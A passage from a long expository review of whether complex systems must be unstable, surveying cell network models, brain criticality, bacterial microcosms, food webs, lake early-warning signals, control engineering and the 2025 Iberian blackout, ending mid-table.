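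Park, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Models of Cell Processes are Far from the Edge of Chaos*, studied 72 models from the same database, after corrections that affected 18 of them. They also found sensitivities close to 1 with the usual measure, but they disagreed with it about which parts to flip, how long to wait and which differences to count.

Of the 72 models, 63 include parts that represent outside signals, such as a hormone or the supply of a sugar. Park and colleagues calculate that fewer than a quarter of random networks have such parts. Nothing inside the model changes these parts, so flipping one permanently changes the surroundings, and the disturbance cannot die out. When Park and colleagues held the signals fixed and flipped only internal parts, the sensitivities fell well below 1, from about 1 to 0.39 in a model of gut bacteria.

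The effect of a disturbance after one step also turned out to be a poor predictor of its long-run effect. In a model of tumour invasion, most disturbances vanish at once, which gives a sensitivity below 1, but the few that survive lead to such different outcomes that the average long-run difference is large. A model of cell division in the plant *Arabidopsis* has a sensitivity above 1.2, and a single flip leaves an average of more than 1.7 parts in a different state in the long run. This model has only one attractor, a cycle of 11 states. The difference persists because the disturbed copy runs through the same cycle earlier or later, not because the model is chaotic.

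Park and colleagues excluded such differences in timing by comparing each part's average activity over time in the disturbed and undisturbed copies. They called the total difference "fragility", which is zero for the *Arabidopsis* model. With outside signals fixed, only two of the 72 models had a fragility above 1. The chance that flipping a random internal part would change the final pattern of activity was not much above 20% in any model.

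The two papers therefore agree about the immediate response but disagree about whether it is the right test of criticality. The long-run measures are more relevant to whether steady behaviour can last. A process that reacts strongly to a disturbance and then recovers is both responsive and stable, even if its sensitivity is close to 1.

Holding outside signals fixed is reasonable when studying one process, but in a living cell many of those signals come from other processes. Park and colleagues accept that the cell as a whole could be critical even if each process is ordered. Their results also concern models, which may be more orderly than cells because biologists often build them to reproduce functions that work reliably.

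Some evidence comes from living cells. *Ensembles, Dynamics, and Cell Types* (2019) reviews studies of how many genes change their activity when researchers disable one gene in yeast. Two analyses found the distribution expected at a critical point, but a larger data set of 1,200 mutants suggested that yeast is slightly on the ordered side of that point. If so, disturbances spread some way through the gene network before dying out.

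### Sandpiles and power laws

A magnet is critical at only one temperature, which an external source has to set. In 1987 Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld described a model that reaches a critical point without such tuning, a behaviour they called self-organised criticality. In its best-known version, grains fall one at a time on random squares of a grid. A square that holds four grains topples and passes one grain to each of its four neighbours, which may then topple too. Grains that cross the edge of the grid are lost.

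Grains accumulate on a nearly empty grid because hardly any toppling occurs, while on an overfull grid a single added grain starts avalanches that carry many others over the edge. The pile therefore settles at a level where, on average, one grain leaves for each one that arrives. In a large pile, a grain needs many topplings to reach the edge, so the average avalanche is large, even though most avalanches are tiny.

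This model is critical and has a lasting regime. The average number of grains per square stays at about 2.1, and the proportions of small and large avalanches stay the same. Someone who knew only the average height could predict these statistics but not the size of the next avalanche, which can be calculated exactly from the height of every square and the place where the next grain will land. All this depends on grains arriving slowly enough for each avalanche to end before the next grain falls, a condition that many real systems do not meet.

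At a critical point, the sizes of avalanches typically follow a power law, in which the frequency of events of size x is proportional to x^(−τ) for some constant τ. Researchers have often treated a power law in their data as evidence of criticality, but much simpler processes also produce one. Suppose that a disturbance starts at size 1, grows exponentially at rate a, and has a constant chance b per unit of time of stopping. It exceeds size x if it lasts longer than ln(x)/a, so

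P(size > x) = x^(−b/a)

If a is twice b, 10% of disturbances exceed size 100 and 1% exceed size 10,000. The frequency of disturbances of size x then falls as x^(−1.5). The standard theory of critical cascades predicts the same exponent, and the two early analyses of yeast found it. But this process is not near a boundary between two kinds of behaviour, and a small change in a or b changes the exponent only slightly.

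A power law is therefore consistent with criticality but does not prove it. Stronger evidence would come from moving a system across the supposed boundary and observing disturbances die out on one side and spread on the other.

### The dispute about the brain

In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz found that bursts of activity in slices of rat brain followed a power law with an exponent close to 1.5. This would be expected if each active nerve cell activated one other cell on average, so that bursts neither faded quickly nor took over the network. *Why Brain Criticality Is Clinically Relevant* lists advantages that theorists attribute to this state, including better transmission and storage of information and sensitivity to a wider range of stimulus strengths.

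Supporters see a critical brain as stable, not as about to break down. *Does the brain's E:I balance really shape long-range temporal correlations?* describes criticality as "perhaps the main way that nature produces stable complex systems". According to the same paper, the most popular explanation of how the brain stays critical is a balance between cells that excite others and cells that inhibit them.

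The evidence is mixed. *Self-organized criticality as a fundamental property of neural systems* (Hesse and Gross, 2014) reports signs of criticality in cell cultures, brain slices and anaesthetised animals, but inconsistent results from awake animals and people. This gap is serious because the supposed benefits of criticality are for working brains, which receive far more input than a slice in a dish.

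Some later reviews are more favourable. In *How critical is brain criticality?* (2022), Jordan O'Byrne and Karim Jerbi propose measuring how far a brain is from the critical point, which they think may help in studying mental states and illness. In *Is criticality a unified setpoint of brain function?* (2025), Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew analysed 140 data sets published between 2003 and 2024. They attribute a long-standing controversy to a choice of method unrelated to what the brain is doing, and they see criticality as a unifying principle of brain function.

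Critics doubt that the usual measurements can distinguish a critical brain from a non-critical one. In *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality* (2017), Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe found the same power laws in model networks away from any critical point, even when they replaced the interacting cells with independent random ones. More recordings of the same type will not resolve this objection, since both explanations predict the same pattern.

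Brain injuries could provide another test, but it is not clear what the hypothesis predicts about them. *Investigating structural and functional aspects of the brain's criticality in stroke* cites work that links strokes to a loss of criticality and recovery to its return, but adds that the brain might remain critical even after a serious injury. If patients whose brains had clearly left the critical point could still talk and reason, criticality would not be necessary for these abilities, though it might still be useful.

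### Which tasks benefit

The evidence that the edge of chaos is useful is strongest for tasks that require memory. *A synthesis and a practical approach to complex systems* accepts that Mitchell and colleagues refuted λ as an indicator, but describes artificial neural networks whose memory was greatest near the boundary between order and chaos.

Kauffman's networks suggest that the best value of s depends on the task. The effect of a single input after n steps is proportional to sⁿ, so after ten steps 0.1% of it remains if s is 0.5, and 66% remains if s is 0.96. But random errors persist for just as long as useful inputs. A value of s close to 1 therefore suits a network whose output should depend on a long sequence of inputs, while a much lower value suits one whose output should stay the same despite noise.

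In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to training data. They trained separate copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is small by current standards, to predict the future states of cellular automata, using a single eight-entry rule for each copy. They then froze the inner layers and trained only the input and output layers on three new tasks. Two were puzzles about sequences of changing shapes, and the third was predicting moves in games between strong chess players.

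Models that had learned from more complex patterns generally needed less training to reach 80% accuracy on the puzzles and predicted chess moves more accurately. Rules with intricate local structures gave the best average results at chess. Some random-looking rules, including numbers 105, 146 and 150, gave poor results on chess and the harder puzzle. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is a "sweet spot" of complexity, and conjecture that creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity.

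Zhang and colleagues report a positive correlation between complexity and performance, but their evidence that performance peaks at the edge of chaos is weaker, because the decline at the chaotic end depends on particular rules. Under rules 105 and 150, a cell's next state depends on whether the number of 1s among three cells is odd or even. No single cell gives any information about that next state, which can make such rules hard for neural networks to learn, however random or orderly the resulting pattern looks. Zhang and colleagues also cite Mitchell and colleagues' 1993 replication of Packard's experiment as showing that rules near the edge are better at complex tasks, but Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the experiment gave no firm evidence for this.

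Work on this kind of training has continued, for example in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026). But even a clear peak in performance would suggest only that patterns with some structure, neither trivial nor close to random, make good training data. It would not show that the trained network is itself at the edge of chaos, because a network can learn from chaotic data and still respond stably to small changes in its input.

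## Experiments and field records from ecosystems

Ecologists can test May's prediction on small communities of microbes, because they can choose the number of species and partly control how strongly the species affect one another. Communities in lakes, seas and soils formed without human help, but ecologists cannot repeat their history. Experiments can also cover more generations than field records do. Bacteria may divide several times a day, so a two-week experiment can follow more generations than a century of records on a slow-growing fish.

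### Adding species to bacterial communities

Hu, Amor and colleagues built communities of 2 to 48 species from a library of 48 land bacteria (*Emergent phases of ecological diversity and dynamics mapped in microcosms*, 2022). They strengthened the interactions between species by adding nutrients. Better-fed populations grow larger and change their surroundings more, for example by making them more acidic, so each species affects the others more (MIT News, *What drives ecosystems to instability?*).

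As either the number of species or the strength of their interactions rose, the communities went through three phases. At first, all the species coexisted at steady numbers. Then some died out, and the rest settled at steady numbers. In the last phase, the populations kept fluctuating. Simulations with the Lotka–Volterra equations had predicted this order.

May's criterion predicts the loss of stability in the last phase, and because the researchers changed both quantities themselves, the experiment is much better evidence than a comparison between existing ecosystems. But it supports a modified version of his conclusion. Aparicio and Liu (2023), in *Distinct dynamic phases observed in bacterial microcosms*, a commentary on the experiment, point out that communities generally lost species before they lost stability. May took the full list of species as given and asked only whether their equilibrium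 was stable, whereas in the experiment a community could lose a few species and remain stable.

Under the same conditions, the fluctuating communities kept more of their species than the steady ones did, so instability did not mean collapse. The communities were random selections from a library of species, and most of their interactions were competitive. This makes them a good test of May's mathematics but a poor guide to forests or lakes, whose species have lived together for a long time.

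Whether species compete, cooperate or eat one another does not change the order of the phases, but it does change where the boundaries between them lie, although MIT News reported that only the strength of the interactions matters in the theory behind the experiment. In the simulations that accompanied the experiment, communities became unstable with fewer species when the two species in each pair had similar effects on each other, and with more species when the effects were opposed, as Allesina and Tang's formula would suggest. Fluctuations were less common when no cells arrived from outside to replace species that had nearly vanished.

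In a follow-up, *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities*, Hu, Barbier and colleagues (2025) made 17 communities of 20 species each and followed them for 12 days, diluting them daily into fresh medium. Eight communities fluctuated and nine settled down, although all had the same initial number of species and the same food supply. So these two quantities determine how likely a community is to be steady, but not whether a particular community will be.

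The fluctuating communities had about twice as many surviving species as the steady ones and were easier to invade. When the researchers introduced a new species on day 6, it established itself in 8 of 61 attempts in fluctuating communities and in 1 of 60 in steady ones. Hu and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to interactions between species, because the populations were so large that chance births and deaths would average out. But 12 days is short, and some of the fluctuating communities may have been slowly settling into a steady state.

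*Transition from global stability to multiple attractors in microcosms* describes another experiment, which looked for alternative attractors in about 100 communities of soil bacteria. According to its supplementary materials, the researchers used a library of 54 species and grew each community from eight starting mixtures over seven daily cycles. Communities with few species and weak interactions reached the same state from every starting mixture. With more species or stronger interactions, a community could end in one of several states, some steady and some fluctuating. Ben Arous and colleagues' calculations also predict many alternative resting states once interactions become strong enough, though for a different kind of model.

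The number of species did not produce all the alternative states. Some communities could become either acidic with little growth or alkaline with a lot of growth, through a biological mechanism that does not depend on a large random network. Finding two regimes in an ecosystem therefore does not show that its complexity produced them.

Communities taken from nature can also reach a stable composition. *Context-dependent dynamics lead to the assembly of functionally distinct microbial communities* reports on bacteria from the water inside ten pitcher plants, which trap insects. The researchers fed the bacteria ground crickets and moved them to fresh medium every three days, 21 times in total. Each community settled into its own steady composition. The ten communities together contained 889 distinguishable genetic types, but no single community had to keep all of them. Each transfer diluted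 the culture only by half, so a population had to double only once every three days to maintain its size. The 63 days may therefore cover little more than 20 generations.

Aparicio and Liu ask what the three phases imply for the bacteria in the human gut, which keep a fairly steady composition unless antibiotics or a drastic change in diet disturb them. Nobody knows whether they are in the first phase or the second, or how close they are to the third. A steady record isn't enough to tell, because communities just inside the boundary and far from it would both look steady.

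### Stability in 116 food webs

If size and interaction strength made natural communities unstable, larger and more connected food webs should need stronger self-regulation to remain stable. *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* (Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues, 2016) tested this on 116 webs from seas, fresh water and land. The webs came from published models that fisheries scientists built with Ecopath, a tool that combines data on how much of each species there is, what it eats and how fast it grows.

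The researchers used these data to calculate how strongly each species affects every other, and entered the results in a Jacobian matrix for each web. They set self-regulation to zero and found the largest real part of any eigenvalue. This number is the amount of self-regulation each species would need for the web to be stable, if all species had the same amount.

The number of species and connectance each explained less than 0.001% of the differences in stability. May's combined measure, σ√(SC), explained 4%, a relationship that was statistically detectable, despite the paper's title, but extremely weak. Jacquet and colleagues then scrambled the webs, keeping the number of species, the connectance and σ the same, to find out which features of real webs had suppressed the relationship.

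| Version of the food webs | Slope of required self-regulation against complexity | Differences explained by complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.005 | 4% |
| Strong links no longer concentrated near the bottom of the web | 0.003 | 0.2% |
| Direction of feeding links also scrambled | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| Paired effects of predator and prey no longer correlated | 0.06 | 20% |
| Strengths drawn from a normal distribution | 0.24 | 65% |
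| All of these features removed | 0.33 | 66% |

In fully random webs the slope was more than 60 times as steep as in real ones, so May's mathematics works well for networks that meet his assumptions. Real webs depart from his prediction mainly because they have many weak links and a few very strong ones. The pairing of effects also contributes, as Allesina and Tang's theory predicts.

The effect of weak links in the real webs contradicts that theory, under which weak links make predator–prey networks less stable for a given σ. Jacquet and colleagues suggest that network size explains the difference. The theory describes networks of hundreds of species or more, where the exact distribution of interaction strengths hardly matters, while the real webs had 6 to 54 species. In these small webs, the eigenvalue that determines stability often came from a group of only two to five species.

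Larger and more connected webs also had weaker links on average, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between σ and the product SC. Under May's criterion, weaker links can keep such webs stable. But this trade-off alone doesn't explain the result, because the scrambled webs kept it and still became less stable as complexity rose.

These results are stability calculations based on field data, not observations of the 116 ecosystems recovering from disturbances. Ecopath assumes that every population is at equilibrium. The data do not include self-regulation, which could rise or fall with complexity, but adding it in proportion to each species' biomass did not change the result. Many of the models lump plankton and small animals into broad groups, but the result was the same when only the 37 most detailed webs were used.

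Results from other studies are mixed. According to Jacquet and colleagues, *Interaction strengths in balanced carbon cycles*, by Neutel and Thorne, also found no relationship between complexity and stability in 21 soil food webs, while another study of 21 webs found that more complex ones were slightly more stable. *Mediating role of food web structure in linking diversity to multidimensional stability* notes that field studies have linked a larger number of groups in a food web to both higher and lower stability.

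The results from the bacterial experiments and the food webs are compatible because they concern different questions. Adding random species to a community, with everything else unchanged, tends to destabilise it. Food webs in the field have already survived, and those with more species also differ from the smaller ones in other ways. The food webs are more relevant to the claim that complexity requires instability, and they are evidence against it within the range of sizes studied.

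### Chaotic food webs that last

The best-known demonstration of chaos in a complex food web comes from a tank of plankton. For *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community* (2008), Benincà, Huisman and colleagues took bacteria, several kinds of algae and the small animals that feed on them from the Baltic Sea. They kept them in a laboratory and sampled them twice a week for 2,319 days, more than six years. Populations rose and fell by several orders of magnitude, and their Lyapunov exponents were positive, a sign of chaos. Forecasts of species' abundances worked only 15 to 30 days ahead.

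The food web nevertheless lasted at least 77 times as long as the longest of those forecast horizons. Benincà and colleagues concluded that a complex food web can persist without being stable. Their food web is a counterexample to the idea that an ecosystem must either stabilise or collapse.

*Chaos theory discloses triggers and drivers of plankton dynamics in stable environment* praises the care taken in the experiment but raises two problems. First, there was only one tank, so the result shows that a chaotic food web can last for six years, but not how often one would. Second, external factors such as light and temperature may not have been constant enough, and if they varied irregularly, the plankton could have been responding to those changes.

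Researchers have since found similar behaviour in much simpler systems. *Asymmetric interactions and feast–famine cycles drive chaos in microbial populations* describes a model, based on cultures of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, in which just two types of the bacterium behave chaotically when fed at regular intervals. *Intrinsic nonlinear dynamics drive single-species systems* reports chaos-like fluctuations in a single species under constant conditions. A community therefore does not need many species to be chaotic, so chaos in a plankton tank is weak evidence that the community's complexity caused it.

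A community can also look steady as a whole while its many species fluctuate chaotically. Mallmin, Traulsen and De Monte (2024), in *Chaotic turnover of rare and abundant species*, simulated communities with strong interactions in which a small amount of immigration prevented extinction. Each species was rare for long periods and abundant for shorter ones, and the order in which species became abundant looked random. Yet at any time a few species were abundant and most were rare, in proportions that stayed the same and resembled those of marine plankton. In such a community, one could predict how many species would be common a year ahead, but not which ones. Because this is a model, the resemblance shows only that chaos could produce the pattern in the sea.

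It is harder to establish how common chaos is in nature. Rogers, Johnson and Munch examined 172 population records from around the world in *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems* (2022). They first tested several detection methods on simulated series that they knew to be chaotic or not, then applied them to the field records. They found evidence of chaos in more than 30% of the records, most often among plankton and insects and least often among birds and mammals. Traditional single-variable models classed fewer than 10% as chaotic, but such models can miss chaos that arises from interactions between species.

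A share like this depends heavily on the error rates of the tests. If a test detects a fraction h of the chaotic series and wrongly flags a fraction f of the others, then

true share = (flagged share − f)/(h − f)

Suppose a test flags 30% of records as chaotic and detects 80% of those that truly are. The true share of chaotic records is about 29% if the test wrongly flags 10% of the others, but only 9% if it wrongly flags 25%. Simulations can be used to estimate the detection and false-positive rates, but the estimates apply to field records only if the simulated series have similar lengths, noise and seasonal cycles.

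According to *Intrinsic nonlinear dynamics drive single-species systems*, most experimental time series are too short to reveal chaos. Failing to find chaos in a record therefore does not show that the population is stable.

### Driving yeast and a lake towards collapse

Critical slowing down is easiest to observe in a system that researchers can push towards a known tipping point many times. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues did this with baker's yeast in *Generic indicators for loss of resilience before a tipping point leading to population collapse* (2012). Yeast cells break down sucrose in the space between the cell membrane and the outer wall, and most of the resulting sugar leaks out, so neighbouring cells share it. A sparse population may therefore starve in a medium that feeds a dense one well.

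Each day the researchers moved a small part of every population into fresh medium. At a dilution factor of 1,400, they kept one part in 1,400, so the population had to double about ten and a half times to recover its size by the next day. They increased the dilution and followed replicate populations that started at different densities to map the stable density and the threshold below which a population died out. As these two densities came closer together, the populations became more vulnerable to disturbances, and their fluctuations grew larger and lasted longer, as the theory predicts.

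*Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* reproduces these trends from the original data and gives a critical dilution factor of 1,600. In a yeast experiment described in *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, populations were stable at a dilution factor of 1,400 and died out at 1,600. A model fitted to the data put the tipping point at about 1,505.

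The exact threshold is therefore uncertain even in the laboratory. According to the second paper, the closer a population is to the tipping point, the longer it takes to determine whether it is stable. In the simple model of a disappearing attractor, the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the distance to the tipping point, so a population at a quarter of the distance takes twice as long to recover.

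Carpenter, Cole and colleagues tried the method on a whole ecosystem in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). Over three years they gradually added fish-eating fish to a lake in Wisconsin, which reduced the number of smaller fish and changed the rest of the food web. They monitored a neighbouring lake, which they left alone. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, reports that variance and the correlation between successive measurements rose as the lake approached the shift. The signals appeared more than a year before the shift was complete.

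This experiment is the strongest field demonstration of the warning signals, because the researchers caused the shift and had a second lake for comparison. But they had only one manipulated lake and one comparison lake. A method that gave false alarms in half of all undisturbed lakes would have a 50% chance of giving none in a single comparison lake. The researchers also knew which lake was changing and why, whereas a manager usually has to work out both from the data.

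### Warning signals in nine lakes

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the signals under conditions closer to those a lake manager would face. They used plankton records from nine lakes, including Windermere in England, Lake Kinneret in Israel and Lake Kasumigaura in Japan. They cut the records off before any shift, which left them 9 to 30 years long, with a median of 17.

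The researchers first decided which shifts were critical transitions, meaning jumps to another regime when a slow change in conditions passes a threshold. They looked for a sudden change over time, a matching jump when they plotted plankton against temperature and nutrients, and two separate clusters of plankton densities. They also looked for signs of hysteresis. Of the 18 records of total algae or total animal plankton, two for each lake, only four met the criteria. Many of the others contained abrupt changes of other kinds.

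They then tested the signals on records of individual groups of plankton, 44 from communities heading for a critical transition and 242 from communities that were not. They pooled all the indicators of each type. The best type combined several plankton groups and checked for an alarm each time new data arrived. It classified 59% of cases correctly in monthly data (95% range 38–77%) and 71% in yearly data (47–87%). Both ranges include 50%, so neither result was clearly better than chance.

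The table gives hit rates and false alarms for two of the individual methods, EWSNet and eigenMAF. EWSNet is a machine-learning model trained to recognise approaching transitions, shown here in two versions whose training data differed in scale. EigenMAF is a multi-species indicator based on the combination of populations that most resembles its recent values. O'Brien and colleagues found that eigenMAF performed best across all conditions. The last column shows what the error rates would mean if 15% of monitored systems were about to tip, roughly the share in their sample.

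| Method | Data | Transitions detected | False alarms in other records | Alarms that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWSNet, unscaled | monthly | 92% | 80% | 17% |
| EWSNet, unscaled | yearly | 88% | 94% | 14% |
| EWSNet, scaled | monthly | 12% | 23% | 8% |
| EWSNet, scaled | yearly | 8% | 3% | 32% |
| eigenMAF | monthly | 62% | 51% | 18% |
| eigenMAF | yearly | 70% | 48% | 20% |

A manager who picked systems at random would be right 15% of the time. Most of the alarms hardly improve on this. The exception, scaled EWSNet on yearly data, misses 92% of the transitions, and its advantage depends on a false-alarm rate too small to estimate precisely. The unscaled version detects nearly every transition because it raises an alarm almost every time. That might be worthwhile if acting needlessly had very minor consequences and missing a transition had very severe ones.

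Even these results are optimistic. Researchers have to remove long-term trends and seasonal cycles before testing the signals, and they can do this in several ways. For each type of signal, O'Brien and colleagues chose the method that worked best on the lakes they already knew had tipped. This raised the probability of a correct answer by up to 0.24, but a manager who doesn't know the outcome couldn't make the same choice. However, EWSNet's developers recommend adapting it to each lake, which O'Brien and colleagues didn't do, so an adapted version might do better.

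The test itself also has limitations. All 44 records of approaching transitions come from the four shifts that met the criteria, so they are not independent. Individual groups of plankton may not show the slowing that affects the community as a whole. The researchers call the classification that separates hits from false alarms a "best guess". If they misclassified a lake, some of the false alarms could have been correct.

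According to the review of warning signals, theory gives the strongest reason to expect these signals to work in shallow lakes. The review describes a study of lake sediments showing that the water had flickered between clear and murky for years before it stayed murky. But *Distinctive patterns and signals at major environmental events and collapse zone boundaries* cites work showing that the usual indicators do not always rise before a transition and that variance can fall. The absence of a warning therefore gives managers little reason to think an ecosystem is safe.

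O'Brien and colleagues suggest measuring a community's stability directly, by estimating its changing Jacobian matrix from records of several species. The method doesn't require a tipping point, so it could also detect other losses of stability. They cite encouraging results for fish but did not test the method on their nine lakes.

### Identifying a tipping point in the field

In the yeast experiments, researchers started populations at different densities under identical conditions, and some grew while others died. This shows directly that there are two regimes. In the field, a jump between two levels may occur because the ecosystem has alternative regimes, but also because conditions jumped or because the ecosystem responds steeply but reversibly to a gradual change.

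A critical transition differs from a steep, reversible response mainly in its hysteresis. Researchers can observe hysteresis only if conditions move back far enough after the shift, and many records end before that happens. O'Brien and colleagues accept that some of the lakes they excluded may have tipped undetected. They also cite studies of lake algae and of many stressed ecosystems worldwide that found no consistent evidence of alternative equilibria or tipping points.

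The collapse of cod in the Northwest Atlantic in the 1990s is a well-known possible case of hysteresis. *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems* reports few signs of recovery after 30 years of a fishing ban. If fishing were the only thing that mattered, this would suggest that the stock had moved to another regime. But water temperature, food and predators may also have changed, and the record alone can't show whether the cod would have recovered if these had stayed the same.

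Some regime shifts may escape notice even in waters that researchers monitor regularly. *A spatial regime shift from predator to prey dominance* describes a coast where small fish called sticklebacks replaced perch and pike. Once sticklebacks were abundant, they kept the number of young perch and pike low, which helped the sticklebacks stay dominant. The change spread gradually from the open sea towards the inner archipelago, so an average over the whole coast would have shown a slow trend. The regular surveys did not count fish as small as sticklebacks and concentrated on inner areas that the shift had not yet reached.

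Short records make all of these problems worse. If a population's deviations die out at a rate of k per year, its values in successive years have a correlation of e^(−k). If k, the recovery rate, halves from 1 to 0.5, the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.61. But an estimate of this correlation from eight years of data, about half the median record in the lake study, has a typical error of 0.33, larger than the change itself.

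Measuring every month barely helps. The correlation between successive months would rise from 0.92 to 0.96, but the typical error is also 0.04, because twelve times as many measurements still cover only a few recovery times. An experimenter can cut the error to a tenth by running 100 replicate populations, but Windermere is a single lake with no replicates.

The longest of the nine lake records covered 30 years, which is too short to reliably distinguish a stable regime from a slow transient. A system moving slowly away from an unstable equilibrium can look settled for a century.

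## Engineered systems in operation

Engineers choose the parts of an aircraft or a power station and usually know the rules each part follows, whereas nobody chose the species in Windermere or how they affect one another. Engineers can add self-regulation and leave out troublesome links before the system runs. How long the system then stays stable depends largely on how well they foresaw its operating conditions.

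### Control, margins and modules

A feedback controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target and pushes it back. If a deviation x would grow at rate a on its own, and the controller pushes against it with strength k, then

dx/dt = (a − k)x

If deviations from a target grow at rate a without control, and a feedback controller reduces them at rate k, the target is stable whenever k is greater than a. With a = 0.2 and k = 1.2, deviations decay at rate 1. Thermostats and autopilots use this kind of feedback, which provides the self-regulation represented by d in May's criterion.

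Delay limits how strong a controller can be. Suppose that a is zero and the controller responds to the deviation as it was a time τ ago:

dx/dt = −kx(t − τ)

This system is stable only if kτ, the controller's strength multiplied by its delay, is less than π/2. A controller with k = 1 per second tolerates a delay of up to about 1.57 seconds, and one ten times as strong tolerates only about 0.157 seconds. With a longer delay, the controller keeps pushing in the same direction after the deviation has reversed, and the oscillations grow. People can scald themselves in a similar way if they keep turning up a shower that is slow to warm.

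Engineers also leave margins and install backups. Grid operators commonly plan by the N−1 criterion, which requires a grid to keep working after losing any one of its N major parts. Backups help most when they fail independently. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses. But if 1% of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood, both fail about 11 times in a million uses, and about 10 of those failures come from the shared cause.

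Limits on inputs keep a system within the conditions its designers tested it under. A fuse cuts off a current that would melt the wiring, but it also switches off whatever the wiring supplies. Many protective devices acting at once can therefore shut down a system while protecting each of its parts.

Weak links between groups of parts make a large system easier to understand. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the links within each group are strong and those between groups are weak. His example was a building whose well-insulated rooms contain poorly insulated cubicles. Suppose that temperature differences within a room decay exponentially at a rate of 2 per hour, and those between rooms at 0.01 per hour. After three hours, differences within a room have fallen to about 0.25% of their original size, and those between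 rooms to 97%. An engineer can therefore study each room separately over a few hours, and treat it as having a single temperature over a few weeks.

Modules may not stay independent. Crutchfield (2020), in *The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems*, argues that as people connect and reuse components, the components' behaviour becomes correlated, and new patterns appear that cut across the original modules. He thinks a power grid could become less stable as it grows, because measures against local failures can spread them. But nearly all his examples, such as the 1987 stock market crash, are failures, so they can't show how often growth makes a designed system fragile. He accepts that his proposed mechanism still needs testing.

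### Robust to expected disturbances

In 1999, Jean Carlson and John Doyle proposed a more exact account of this kind of fragility. According to their theory of highly optimised tolerance, a design that handles expected disturbances very efficiently becomes more vulnerable to unexpected ones and to its own flaws.

Suppose a forester has 12 kilometres of firebreak to divide between the dry and wet sides of a forest. The dry side has 90% of the fires. If a side has r kilometres of firebreak, a fire there burns 36/r hectares. The average area burned per fire is smallest with 9 kilometres on the dry side and 3 on the wet side.

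| Firebreak on dry and wet sides | Average area burnt, 90% of fires on the dry side | Average area burnt, 90% of fires on the wet side |
|---|---|---|
| 9 km and 3 km | 4.8 hectares | 11.2 hectares |
| 6 km and 6 km | 6 hectares | 6 hectares |

The optimised forest loses 20% less than the evenly divided one when fires start where the forester expects. If the pattern reverses, it loses nearly twice as much.

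The same rule applies to any number of places. If pᵢ is the probability that a fire starts in place i, and rᵢ is the length of firebreak there, the best design minimises the sum of pᵢ/rᵢ for a fixed total length of firebreak. The sum is smallest when pᵢ/rᵢ² is the same everywhere, because moving a short stretch of firebreak from one place to another then brings no gain. This makes rᵢ proportional to √pᵢ. A place where fires are 100 times rarer gets a tenth as much firebreak, and a fire there burns ten times the area. With many such places, the sizes of fires can follow a power law.

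Carlson and Doyle also simulated forests on a grid, where fire spreads between neighbouring trees. In a random forest, the number of trees left after a fire is greatest near a critical density of about 59%, because in denser forests one spark can burn most of the grid. Their optimised forests were denser than this but still lost few trees, because firebreaks divided them into compartments. These forests were robust to sparks in the expected places, but could suffer huge losses if the pattern of sparks changed or a firebreak had a gap.

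In the alternative theory, self-organised criticality, large failures can start from ordinary disturbances, as large avalanches do in the sandpile model. Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) suggested, based partly on 15 years of North American blackout statistics, that power grids behave similarly, because rising demand pushes them towards a critical point and the repairs and upgrades after blackouts push them back. But both theories predict power laws, so blackout sizes alone are not enough to show which is right. Examining particular failures is more informative. Highly optimised tolerance predicts that large failures come from disturbances that designers gave little weight, and that changing the design changes which disturbances are dangerous.

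Hendrik Bode showed in the 1940s that, in a wide class of feedback loops, control that reduces the effect of disturbances at some frequencies must amplify disturbances at others. Engineers can choose the frequencies at which the amplification occurs, but they cannot avoid this trade-off.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Electricity grids are usually very steady. Generators from Portugal to Turkey supply alternating current in step, at 50 cycles a second. On 24 July 2021, the Iberian Peninsula lost its connection to the rest of this network. *Outage of French-Spanish interconnection on 24 July 2021* (2021), by the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, gives a forest fire as the presumed cause, because smoke makes air a poorer insulator. Automatic systems cut off some customers to match demand to supply. Iberia was back in step after 37 minutes, and all customers had power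 again after about two hours.

On 28 April 2025 the same grid collapsed completely. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, calls this the largest blackout in Europe since Italy's in 2003. A panel of 49 experts, led by engineers from Austria and Hungary, carried out the official investigation and published its final report in March 2026. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel also included an engineer from Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator.

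The day was mild and mostly sunny, and wind and solar plants produced about 70% of Spain's electricity. Voltage control failed. Voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment can raise the voltage nearby by producing reactive power or lower it by absorbing reactive power. A lightly loaded power line produces more reactive power than it absorbs, so voltage tends to rise when less power flows. Reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so each region needs its own equipment to control it.

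In the half hour before the collapse, the grid oscillated twice. From 12:03 to 12:08, voltage and power in Iberia swung 0.63 times a second, which investigators traced to the control electronics of a plant in southern Spain. From 12:19 to 12:22, Iberian generators swung against those in eastern Europe about 0.2 times a second, a pattern engineers knew well. Operators reduced exports to France and reconnected ten power lines to strengthen the grid. They also disconnected some reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. These measures stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage. By 12:32, the voltage on the main 400 kilovolt (kV) grid had settled below 420 kV, within the normal range.

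The table gives the rest of the sequence, drawn from Bialek's account and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a set of slides on the panel's findings.

| Time | Event | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output | about 500 MW |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar units disconnect | 208 MW |
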